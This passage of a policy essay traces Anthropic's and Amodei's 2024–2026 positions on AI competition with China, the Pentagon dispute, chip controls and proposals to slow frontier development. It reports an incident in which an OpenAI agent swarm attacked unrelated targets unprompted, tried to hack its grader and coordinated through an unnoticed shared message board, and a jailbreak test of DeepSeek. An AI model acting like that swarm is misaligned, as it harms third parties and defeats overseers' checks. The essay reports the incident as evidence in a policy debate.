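Amodei took up part of this worry in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he listed, in order of severity, the kinds of actor he feared might use AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state, and has already used AI to repress the Uyghurs. He wrote that he felt no hostility towards China, and that the Chinese people were the most likely victims.

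He put democracies that are competitive in AI second. Non-democratic countries with large data centres came third. They can't develop the best models, but they could seize the data centres that foreign companies build on their territory and use the AI running there. AI companies came fourth, which he found "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but they might, for example, use their products to brainwash millions of customers.

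Amodei's reason for ranking democracies so high is close to what the LessWrong commenters had feared. A leader who wants to turn the army on the public normally needs thousands of people to cooperate, and many of them may refuse, but AI tools need very few operators. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run an army of drones. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee such systems directly. He also observes that some democracies' safeguards are already eroding.

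Amodei would arm democracies anyway, because he sees no other way to resist autocracies that have powerful AI. Tegmark had expected nuclear deterrence to keep the peace, but Amodei isn't sure it would work against a "country of geniuses". AI might locate nuclear submarines, manipulate weapons operators, or disable the satellites that detect a launch. Drones and cyberdefence would protect a country only if its AI was about as good as the attacker's. He compares democracies to an immune system, which people need to fight disease but which sometimes attacks the body.

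Zvi Mowshowitz found it "curious" that companies came last. They would have the country of geniuses before any government did, although, as Amodei says, much of what they would need to do to build an autocracy would be illegal. Mowshowitz also saw a more fundamental threat to democracy than abuse by leaders. Governments have needed their people as workers, soldiers and sources of new ideas, which is partly why democracies have done well. If AI can fill all these roles, he argued, the foundations of democracy will stop working by default. Amodei makes a similar point about workers, but only in his chapter on the economy. If Mowshowitz is right, a lead for today's democracies would not be enough to keep them democratic.

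### Red lines

Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them "more like our autocratic adversaries". He calls mass propaganda and mass surveillance of a country's own people "bright red lines" that a democracy should never cross. He finds it harder to draw a line for fully autonomous weapons and AI that plans strategy, because both have legitimate uses in defending a democracy. He asks for extreme care with both, and safeguards against abuse.

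Amodei doesn't think existing American law is enough. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, but he thinks the government could probably record every conversation in a public place without violating the Constitution. Until now, nobody could have listened to all those recordings, but AI could transcribe them, connect them and work out the loyalties of much of the population. He would support new civil liberties laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

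The rule gives people abroad weaker protection, because its clearest limits protect citizens from their own government. The reader who asked about the good guys was worried about what the United States does to people in other countries. Amodei does want an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, and he would treat some of them, including certain offensive uses of autonomous weapons, as crimes against humanity. But he does not say who would enforce the taboo against a coalition stronger than everyone else.

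### Deals with autocracies

Greenblatt, who shared Amodei's concern about abuses within democracies, objected to his message to authoritarian governments. He took both of Amodei's essays to imply that democracies should use overwhelming power to undermine authoritarian countries' sovereignty and should not consider including them in deals. He thought this would encourage them to race harder and would reduce the chance of agreements that benefit both sides.

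The 2026 essay gives him grounds for this reading. Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and he wants a dominant coalition to contain those autocracies. He also describes, without quite adopting, the stronger position that autocracy is simply unacceptable once powerful AI exists. The 2024 essay offered its bargain to rivals only if they stopped competing.

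A ruler who expects to lose power if the other side wins has more reason to take risks than one who expects to be safe in second place. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, when coming second was made less disastrous, a catastrophe had to look only about half as bad for a state to join a rival's pause. A promise that China's leaders would keep their country and share the benefits of AI might similarly reduce their fear of losing, if they believed it.

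But Amodei fears that even a stable balance could divide the world into autocratic spheres, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Each government would repress its people, and nobody could overthrow it because only the government would have powerful AI. A deal that guarantees the Chinese government's survival could make that outcome permanent for more than a billion people. Someone who puts the risk of an AI takeover as high as Greenblatt does might accept this to avoid extinction. Amodei thinks the risk is lower, so the deal looks worse to him.

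Amodei is generally sceptical about cooperation, but he makes one exception for AI that helps people make biological weapons. He thinks countries might agree to restrain it because even dictatorships don't want massive bioterrorist attacks. Tegmark had similarly argued that no dictator wants to lose control of AI. The cases differ because a government can block help with bioweapons and keep the rest of its AI, but it would give up military and economic advantages by halting more powerful systems.

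### Autocratic states and aggressive states

Amodei sees a further danger that a country might use AI to gain power over others. Mowshowitz found this odd, since countries have used almost every technology in history that way, and it isn't obviously good or bad for one country to have power over another. He thought the country most likely to try to impose its will on others through AI was presumably the United States.

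*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, published in the magazine *Current Affairs* and on the EA Forum, develops this point at length. It accuses Amodei of a "childish view of the world" in which good democracies race against bad autocracies. The essay argues that autocracy describes how a government treats its own people, and that whether other countries should fear a government depends on whether it is aggressive. By that test, it considers the United States far more dangerous than China, citing the Vietnam War, the wars after September 11, the overthrow of foreign governments and the seizure of Venezuela's president in January 2026. It also associates the word "entente" with the alliances that turned a local conflict into the First World War.

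The distinction is useful because Amodei moves quickly from China's repression at home to the danger that it will conquer others, and offers little evidence for that danger. But the essay overstates the opposite case. It calls China far more rational and trustworthy abroad without mentioning Taiwan, which Beijing claims and which Amodei wants to help defend. It also sets aside Amodei's concern for the Chinese people, arguing that repression inside China does not threaten the United States, though people can care about repression that doesn't threaten them.

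The essay proposes relying on international law. It criticises Amodei for never mentioning the United Nations, and argues that strong American support could enable the organisation to regulate technology. This is hard to reconcile with its description of the Trump administration as "maniacs" who do everything they can to weaken international institutions. If that description is accurate, the United Nations plan will have to wait for a different government. But Amodei's plan would give that same administration a decisive lead if powerful AI arrived as soon as he expects.

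### The dispute with the Pentagon

Within a month of his essay, Amodei had to defend two limits on the American military's use of Anthropic's models. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted companies to provide their models without such restrictions. The use of Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, made relations worse, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The Pentagon claimed an Anthropic executive had raised concerns.

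Anthropic's limits differed slightly from the red lines in Amodei's essay. He had called mass propaganda illegitimate, but it was not one of the two points in dispute. Autonomous weapons were one of those points, although he had placed them among the harder cases. He had advised against rushing to use them without proper safeguards, which is consistent with Anthropic refusing to allow that use for now.

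On February 24, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon would either cut ties and declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make the company adapt its model to the military's needs. Together, the threats imply both that Claude is a danger to the armed forces and that they can't do without it. A defence official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now" (*Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, 2026).

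Anthropic refused two days later, Reuters reported. That day the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that the department wanted to do either of the things Anthropic had ruled out. SecurityWeek quoted him as saying that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, and that the department only wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes". If both sides were sincere, they disagreed mainly about who should decide how the model could be used. But Amodei had already explained that a promise to obey the law might not be enough, because if the government may lawfully record every public conversation, analysing the recordings with AI could count as a lawful purpose.

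Emil Michael, the Pentagon official responsible for technology, argued that the government, not individual companies, should have the final say, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He accused Amodei of having a "God-complex" and of wanting to control the American military personally. There is a serious democratic argument for Michael's position. The case for trusting the United States with powerful AI is that its government answers to voters, and voters can't remove the head of Anthropic. Amodei himself includes AI companies in his list of threats.

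The best answer is that a company isn't commanding anybody by declining to sell something, because the military can buy from someone else. This answer is weaker if one company's AI is much better than the rest, as the official who spoke to Axios implied. It would be weaker still if only one company had the country of geniuses.

The Pentagon carried out its first threat and went to a competitor. OpenAI agreed to provide its models for classified work but ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores, according to The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's, though Altman also called the designation of Anthropic an "extremely scary precedent". The Pentagon had accepted, at least on paper, limits that resemble those it had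 punished Anthropic for keeping. How much these limits restrain the Pentagon depends on whether OpenAI can detect a violation and would be willing to cut off the military over one.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers. In August 2026, a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that this ruling supports restrictions on the use of Claude by the military and by contractors doing Pentagon work. The majority held that the department had sufficient grounds to consider reliance on Claude a national security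 risk. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

The dispute partly supports both sides of the 2025 discussion on LessWrong. A company publicly refused its own country's defence department, sued it and won one of two cases, which is the kind of check Grunewald had in mind. But the executive branch punished the company for insisting on limits, and an appeals court let one of the punishments stand. The AI involved was far weaker than the kind sanyer thought would destroy checks and balances.

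In January, before Anthropic's refusal, Greenblatt praised Amodei's courage in calling for a hard line against abuses by democratic governments, and thought it might do the company significant political harm. Mowshowitz agreed that such lines were hard to draw, but wrote that people have to draw them somewhere, and that it "has to be a painful action if it's going to work". Anthropic's refusal was painful, since it put a $200 million contract at risk and led to the designation. It kept Claude from being used in two ways, but didn't limit what the Pentagon did with anyone else's AI. Limiting that would require Congress to pass the civil liberties laws that Amodei had asked for in his essay.

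## May and June 2026: Anthropic's policy papers on competition with China

On May 14, 2026, Anthropic adopted Amodei's argument about China as a company position in *2028* (2026), which has no named author. The paper uses "we" for the company, refers readers to Amodei's two long essays for what powerful AI will do, and mentions him only as "our CEO". It came out during Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* called the timing no coincidence.

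### Two scenarios for 2028

Both scenarios take place in 2028, when Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived. In the first, Washington has closed the loopholes in its chip controls. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, the lead is growing, and every frontier lab is American. Anthropic compares the leaps it expects in 2028 with Mythos Preview, which it restricted to selected partners in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. China would not make similar leaps until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world economy runs on American AI, and the United States can use its advantage to press Beijing to cooperate on AI governance and trade.

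In the second scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or relaxed the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China still can't make enough good chips, but its companies buy, smuggle or rent American ones. Beijing puts AI to work in its economy and army faster than the United States does, which makes up for slightly worse models. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres to poorer countries, which gives Beijing influence there.

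Anthropic proposes three policies to reach the first scenario. Governments would tighten and enforce the controls on chips and chip-making equipment, including controls on the use of American chips in foreign data centres. They would punish distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's answers. They would also promote American AI abroad so that other countries don't come to depend on Chinese systems.

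In one paper, Anthropic objects to calling this competition a "race" because there is no finish line after which one side has won for good. Later in the same paper, it writes that the contest for leadership "is in large part a race for compute".

### The compute figures

Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. Google and Amazon also make AI chips, so the total American advantage in production is larger than Nvidia's alone.

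These figures compare what two companies make in a year, so they leave out the American chips that Chinese companies obtain. Anthropic itself thinks there are many. It notes that federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion in servers to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. American export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use, so any Chinese company that can pay for such access can do the same. A second study that Anthropic cites counts the compute each country can use, and estimates that America would have about 11 times as much as China's AI sector if Washington strengthened its restrictions.

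An elevenfold compute advantage is roughly what the first scenario needs. If better methods cut the compute required for a given model to a quarter each year, as Amodei estimated in 2025, a 12-month lead takes four times the rival's compute and a 24-month lead takes 16 times. Eleven times the compute therefore gives a lead of about 21 months. But this assumes that the country behind can't save compute by copying its rival's models (distillation), and Anthropic says Chinese laboratories do this on a large scale. The Decoder reported that in February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't estimate how far behind these companies would be without distillation.

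### What the lead is for

*‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asked advocates of racing for their "long-term exit plan". Anthropic answers that a lead would give democracies time to set the rules for AI, deter aggression, and put the United States in a better position to talk to China about safety. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly said that the American lead had brought China to the negotiating table.

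Anthropic also argues on safety grounds that if Chinese laboratories are close behind, companies on both sides will release models sooner and test them less, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It adds that Chinese companies are already less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

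In January, Amodei wanted democracies to use part of their lead to build powerful AI more carefully. Anthropic's paper leaves this out. In its good scenario, American companies keep releasing much stronger models and the lead keeps growing. Less pressure from China might make the companies more careful, but the plan doesn't require it.

Chinese laboratories might also become less careful. Anthropic's plan is meant to put China further behind, and in the 2026 race experiment described earlier, falling behind drove players to take risks.

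### Criticism of the May paper

The paper drew few replies on the forums. Mowshowitz agreed with its position on chip controls, but said he had learned nothing from it and thought a little less of Anthropic because of the jingoistic language. He thought readers would mainly take away that America must race, and he had expected better from a company that wants people to see it as the responsible one.

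Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examined the paper's assumptions in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He was surprised that the paper had produced so little debate in two weeks. He thought this was because many of the people best able to criticise it hope to work for Anthropic or already do, including former Biden officials who shaped AI policy.

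Ding first objected that the timetable had slipped to 2028, since Amodei had said in January 2025 that he expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027. Ding joked that this technology is always two years away from being two years away. The criticism is a little unfair, because Anthropic says it expects such AI by 2028, which is compatible with the earlier dates.

Ding's more important objection was about how quickly AI would change the balance of power. Anthropic says a government could deploy a new military capability in "weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten earlier technologies that affected the whole economy, and found that they spread much more slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armies, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. He expects that organisations will also have to reorganise to use AI. When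 three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any of the code, they had to spend every Friday for a time cleaning up the AI's work.

A reader of the newsletter replied that Ding had barely considered AI that improves itself. If AI can do much of the reorganising, the history of electricity is a poor guide. But even if Ding is only partly right, his point still matters for export controls. Amodei accepts that China will eventually make its own chips, and the controls encourage it to do so sooner. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the United States would have sped up China's chipmaking and might have lost the advantage by the time it mattered.

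Ding also doubted the second scenario, in which China makes up for weaker models by adopting them faster. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has large cloud companies of its own. He was not convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer either. He cited a model by Armstrong and others in which competing teams each know only their own capability. In that model, adding another team increases the danger when capability is low but reduces it when capability is higher. He thought chip controls might still be worthwhile, but that Anthropic should have admitted that they make cooperation with China harder.

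### Anthropic's conditions for a slowdown

On June 4, 2026, three weeks after the scenarios paper, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark. Most of it is about how much of Anthropic's own research AI now does. Near the end, Favaro and Clark write that slowing AI down to gain time would "likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively.

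Anthropic sets demanding conditions for a pause. Several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it, and who settles disputes. If such a system existed, Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause as long as the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

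Favaro and Clark think verification would be harder than it was for nuclear weapons, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, the equipment has many ordinary uses, and a company that secretly carried on could take the lead. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that countries can verify complex agreements, but note that such verification systems took decades to build. Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but they think this would achieve much less because it would only change which company was in the lead.

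Even so, Favaro and Clark consider a verified pause possible in principle, and promise that Anthropic will help develop the systems one would need. This was a change from January, when Amodei called stopping untenable and saw no real means of enforcing it. Their position partly answers Mowshowitz's complaint that Amodei said nothing about preparing for a slowdown.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause. Alex Amadori of ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, pointed LessWrong readers to a post in which his colleagues explained that Anthropic had not called for a pause. His colleagues thought the company was being deliberately vague to please everyone. One reader replied that wanting the option to pause later is a clear position, and a reasonable one for somebody who expects AI to go well if developers take precautions, but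 conceded that it looks like hedging to anyone who expects the present course to end in extinction.

In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) thought Anthropic was right to give the warning but had understated the obstacles. He argued that nobody could enforce a pause without controlling the supply of chips and installing physical means of monitoring them. His main complaint was that Favaro and Clark never mention China, although no global pause could work without it. He thought Beijing was unlikely to take part and had shown interest in safeguards largely to reduce the American advantage, but he still favoured trying.

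Goldstein gives no evidence for this view of Beijing's motives, and the condition about several countries must be meant to include China. But he is right that not naming China avoids a difficult question. In May, Anthropic wanted every frontier laboratory to be American by 2028. If that happened, an agreement among American companies would be enough for a year or two, and Congress could impose it. If China stayed close behind, it would have to join the agreement, and Anthropic would be asking for its help while trying to cut off its supply of chips. Neither paper discusses how Anthropic could pursue both aims.

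Scott Alexander was less pessimistic than Goldstein. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #173*, reproduced his forecasts from that month. Alexander thought that if the United States immediately approached China about a pause, there was a 15 percent chance of a well-designed agreement that satisfied both countries and most people in AI safety. He thought the chance of such an agreement at some point before AI became impossible to stop was about 40 percent. These are guesses, but a government that believes them has good reason to prepare.

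### The coalition in "Policy on the AI Exponential"

Amodei returned to foreign policy in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, about a week after Favaro and Clark's post. He argues that AI will reset all of geopolitics at least as much as nuclear weapons did. He imagines a country with 100 million AI geniuses, which could assign 10 million to military strategy, another 10 million to making drones, and so on. He thinks a nation even three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing American marines from the Second World War.

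He therefore proposes a global coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would defend one another with AI, coordinate their safety rules, and help each other through unemployment crises. To share the benefits of AI, they might approve new drugs jointly or help developing countries adopt the technology. Every member would have to reject AI-powered repression and protect civil liberties. The coalition would begin with sympathetic countries and then admit others willing to meet its standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join. If it doesn't, the coalition would "contain and outcompete" governments that remain committed to repression.

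This is recognisably the entente strategy of 2024, though Amodei no longer uses that name for it.

| | Amodei, October 2024 | Anthropic, May 2026 | Amodei, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sought | A clear advantage, even a temporary one | 12 to 24 months, and growing | No figure |
| Chips | Block or delay adversaries' access | Also close off foreign data centres and distillation | Share among members, deny to adversaries |
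| Benefits | A reward for supporting the coalition's strategy | American AI sold around the world | A reward for membership |
| Pace of AI | Scale up quickly | Speed up adoption | Let governments block unsafe models |
| Hoped-for end | Rivals give up competing | Leverage over Beijing | The whole world joins |

The chip controls and the offer of benefits remained, and the controls became stricter and more detailed. The May paper was also much more openly about China than the 2024 essay, whose plan didn't name the country. But Amodei dropped some of what had alarmed critics. He no longer proposed sending information into autocracies to undermine their governments, and he promised that members would keep full authority over their own affairs. That promise might reassure a hesitant country more than it would Beijing, since members must give up methods of control that Amodei thinks the Chinese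 government depends on.

The biggest change was in domestic policy. The 2024 strategy had included "scaling quickly" as a step. Amodei now wanted independent testers to examine every powerful model for dangers, including loss of control, and wanted the government to be able to block a model's release, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing and a framework on job losses with the essay, and promised substantial money for both, but it published no similar document about the coalition.

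The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described the essay's foreign policy as Cold War logic, in which like-minded democracies wall themselves off from autocracies. The comparison fits the chip controls better than it fits the open membership.

### Replies to the June essay

Amadori argued that a coalition would not end the race. Its members would still have to cut corners on safety to stay ahead, and would probably build a superintelligence that killed everyone. He also thought the losing side would have reason to attack with full military force before the coalition gained a decisive advantage.

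Amodei's own comparison to swordsmen fighting marines makes the second worry more serious, because a government that expects to be so outmatched soon has little to gain by waiting. Amodei could answer that it may join the coalition instead, and that nuclear weapons make an attack suicidal. But in January he had doubted that nuclear deterrence would work against a country of geniuses, and a rival that shared this doubt might want to act while its weapons were still effective.

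The first worry depends on whether the safety rules would work. A commenter defended Amodei by pointing to the mandatory tests and the power to block a release. Amadori replied that these would not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally without releasing it. In *AI 2027*, the system that turns against its makers is an internal model, so a rule about release would come too late. Amadori wanted countries everywhere to restrict the development of powerful AI.

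Nate Soares of MIRI complained, in a post that Mowshowitz quoted, that Amodei had gone back to playing down the danger, with a single throwaway line on loss of control. This is an exaggeration, since Amodei warns that serious risks from autonomous AI may arrive soon and that stricter rules may be necessary if AI threatens humanity as a whole. But he devotes far more space to people misusing AI than to AI escaping human control. Mowshowitz thought all the proposals were useful but called the essay a step back in frankness about the biggest problems.

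He also thought the coalition had just become much harder to build. On June 12, just after the essay appeared, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts. The order made no exception for allies, and Mowshowitz wrote that even Britain was now excluded. Under Amodei's plan, other democracies would enforce chip controls in return for a share in American AI, but they had now seen Washington withdraw that share without warning.

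### The size of the lead in 2026

Anthropic estimated in May that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, though it called such estimates necessarily uncertain. In February, an index had put China's Kimi K2.5, then the best model with freely available weights, nine months behind the best American models. Amodei had put DeepSeek 7 to 10 months behind in early 2025.

All these figures fall short of the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's good scenario. Anthropic predicted a longer lead only if Washington tightened its controls, and in January the Trump administration had moved to relax them, so the shortfall doesn't refute the paper. But Anthropic also argued that an advantage in compute produces better methods and then a durable lead. The United States already had a large advantage in compute, yet the figures show no sign that its lead in models was growing, though they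 were calculated too differently for a close comparison.

At the rate of progress used above, a nine-month lead corresponds to only about 2.8 times as much compute. If the true ratio is close to 11, Chinese companies are making up the difference in some other way. Anthropic blames distillation, while the Chinese engineer who answered Amodei in 2025 would have credited widely shared knowledge and good engineering. The explanation matters for policy because the United States can try to stop distillation but can do little about Chinese companies' engineering.

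An index can cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so American companies may be further ahead than their public models suggest. The February figure could also miss some Chinese progress, because it is for a model with freely available weights, and Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models proprietary.

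Benchmarks can also miss differences that matter in practice. In June, the Chinese company Z.ai presented its GLM-5.2 as roughly equal to Anthropic's recent Opus models at autonomous coding. GLM-5.2 beat Opus 4.8 in a test based on a puzzle game, but Mowshowitz guessed that it would fall short of the best models in real programming work. And benchmarks don't measure how many copies of a model a country has the chips to run.

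A lead of a few months also means a larger gap in capability when AI improves faster. Anthropic reported in June that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months, down from every seven. At the faster rate, a model three months ahead can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long, and one 12 months ahead can complete tasks eight times as long. At the slower rate, those tasks would be about 1.3 and 3.3 times as long.

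Whether American companies could spend six months on safety work, as Amodei had described to ChinaTalk, without falling behind also depends on the size of their lead. If they stopped for that long and Chinese companies carried on at the same pace, a nine-month lead would shrink to three months, while companies that started three months ahead would end up three months behind. The Americans would lose less if Chinese companies advance mainly by copying American models, because there would be nothing new to copy during the pause.

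## September to December 2026: Amodei's call to slow down and his condition about China

In the summer of 2026, before Amodei called for slower AI development that September, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and legal tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development.

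On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his post, which Smith (2026) reproduces in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, he accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The post drew about 170 million views within a week. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had asked LessWrong readers in 2025 what the company should do differently, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Critics on LessWrong had been saying much the same about the race since 2024.

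Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable, so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

### Two reasons for slowing down

Amodei's first reason for slowing down is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. He writes that this is the main reason AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, and that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. In 2024, he had expected slow experiments, missing data and human institutions to limit its effect. He now thinks companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

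His other reason is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated its performance. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, added that OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board. The company noticed this only after the attack on Hugging Face, which took place during a test of the models' hacking ability.

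Amodei acknowledges that the attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worries about a more capable swarm that is just as misaligned. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He refuses to treat the incident as one company's failure because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

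In February 2025, Amodei had told people who wanted a pause that their main task was to produce convincing evidence of danger, and that he expected to learn a lot within a year and a half. The incident, which came to light about a year and a half later, persuaded him to ask for slower progress, though not for a pause. But in 2025 he had been talking about evidence strong enough to move the American and Chinese governments, and the incident had not yet moved them. Smith, an economics blogger, argued two days after the essay appeared that people worried about AI still had to make both the sceptics and China "properly scared".

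### Who would slow down, and how

Amodei proposes three steps, which he says companies and governments need not take strictly in order. In the first, every leading AI company would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to its employees'. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others.

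Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Amodei writes that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. Competitors who agree to hold back a product can easily break antitrust law.

Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance. Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and an agreement with China would need something comparable inside Chinese companies.

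Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, but not to halt training or technical progress, which he expects will still seem fast. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers spent the time on alignment.

Amodei also defends calling for a slowdown now rather than in 2023, when Tegmark's institute asked for a pause. He thinks a pause made little sense then because nobody could have done much with the time. He says the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

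This is a reasonable argument about alignment research, but a slowdown also requires trained evaluators, new laws and a way to check what other countries are doing. Work on those could have started without a 2026 model. Anthropic's June post on AI that builds AI had pointed out that systems for verifying nuclear agreements took decades to develop. If governments had begun in 2023, Amodei's plan would have been easier to carry out.

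### How China limits the slowdown

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls one rule in the essay "the China clause". Under this rule, democracies can slow down only by the amount of American companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Slowing more could let the Chinese projects pull ahead.

Amodei agrees with Treasury Secretary Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger to the world. He expects Chinese developers to run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Even if they avoided a disaster, he thinks China would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. "Carefully preventing" is an odd description, because Amodei wrote the essay partly in response to an American company's agents attacking targets nobody chose.

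Amodei therefore still wants Washington to hold China back. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes Amodei's request that the US government "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". Amodei also wants the government to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote access to data centres in other countries. Anthropic had asked for nearly the same measures in May. Amodei believes these measures will "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" if companies and the government carry them out well. He calls those years the period when AI matters most geopolitically.

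In Amodei's plan, chip controls widen the democracies' lead, and the size of the lead determines how much they can slow down. He wants an extra year or two for alignment, but the index that Mowshowitz cited in February put the best freely available Chinese model nine months behind, and using up a nine-month lead would give him less than one extra year. Stricter controls might lengthen the lead, but Amodei expects this to take years, while the swarm he fears could exist within months. Much of the extra time might therefore come after he most needs it. It would still be useful, because he expects the possible damage to keep growing as AI improves.

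The critical period has also moved later. In February 2025, Amodei placed it in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. Three to five years from September 2026 is 2029 to 2031. He has always accepted that China will eventually make its own advanced chips, so each delay brings the critical period closer to the time when export controls stop working.

### What had changed since January

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but suggested that a lead over China might make a "slight moderation" possible. By September, he was saying that the companies had to slow down.

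The two essays are more similar than these phrases suggest. In both, Amodei argues that democracies should slow down only while they stay ahead of China, and that they should stay ahead by denying it chips. He does not accept a halt in either essay. If democracies had a two-year lead, almost everything the September essay recommends would be consistent with the January one.

Amodei's January and September positions differ mainly in what he thinks will happen if nobody slows down. In January, he thought democracies could gain extra time if they got the chip controls right, and he wrote that much stronger action should wait for stronger evidence of imminent danger. In September, he wrote as though that evidence now existed. He also wanted more time, and spoke of a year or two where he had once mentioned using six months of a two-year lead for safety.

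His proposals also no longer depended entirely on Congress. In January, he had used "the trap" to mean that AI is so powerful and valuable that people find it very hard to restrain at all, and the restraints he proposed depended mainly on governments. The September plan began with a step that a company could take immediately. In January, he had also said he saw no way to achieve coordination with authoritarian governments. The September plan included it as the last numbered step, though he qualified it heavily.

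Amodei still opposed a complete stop. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI will bring great benefits, and he said he believed people could build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he added, it would stop. This partly answers a LessWrong commenter who had asked in January what would make the company stop. Harlan Stewart's complaint about the burden of proof still applies, since Anthropic will keep building unless something convinces it that safety is impossible.

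### What the companies promised and did

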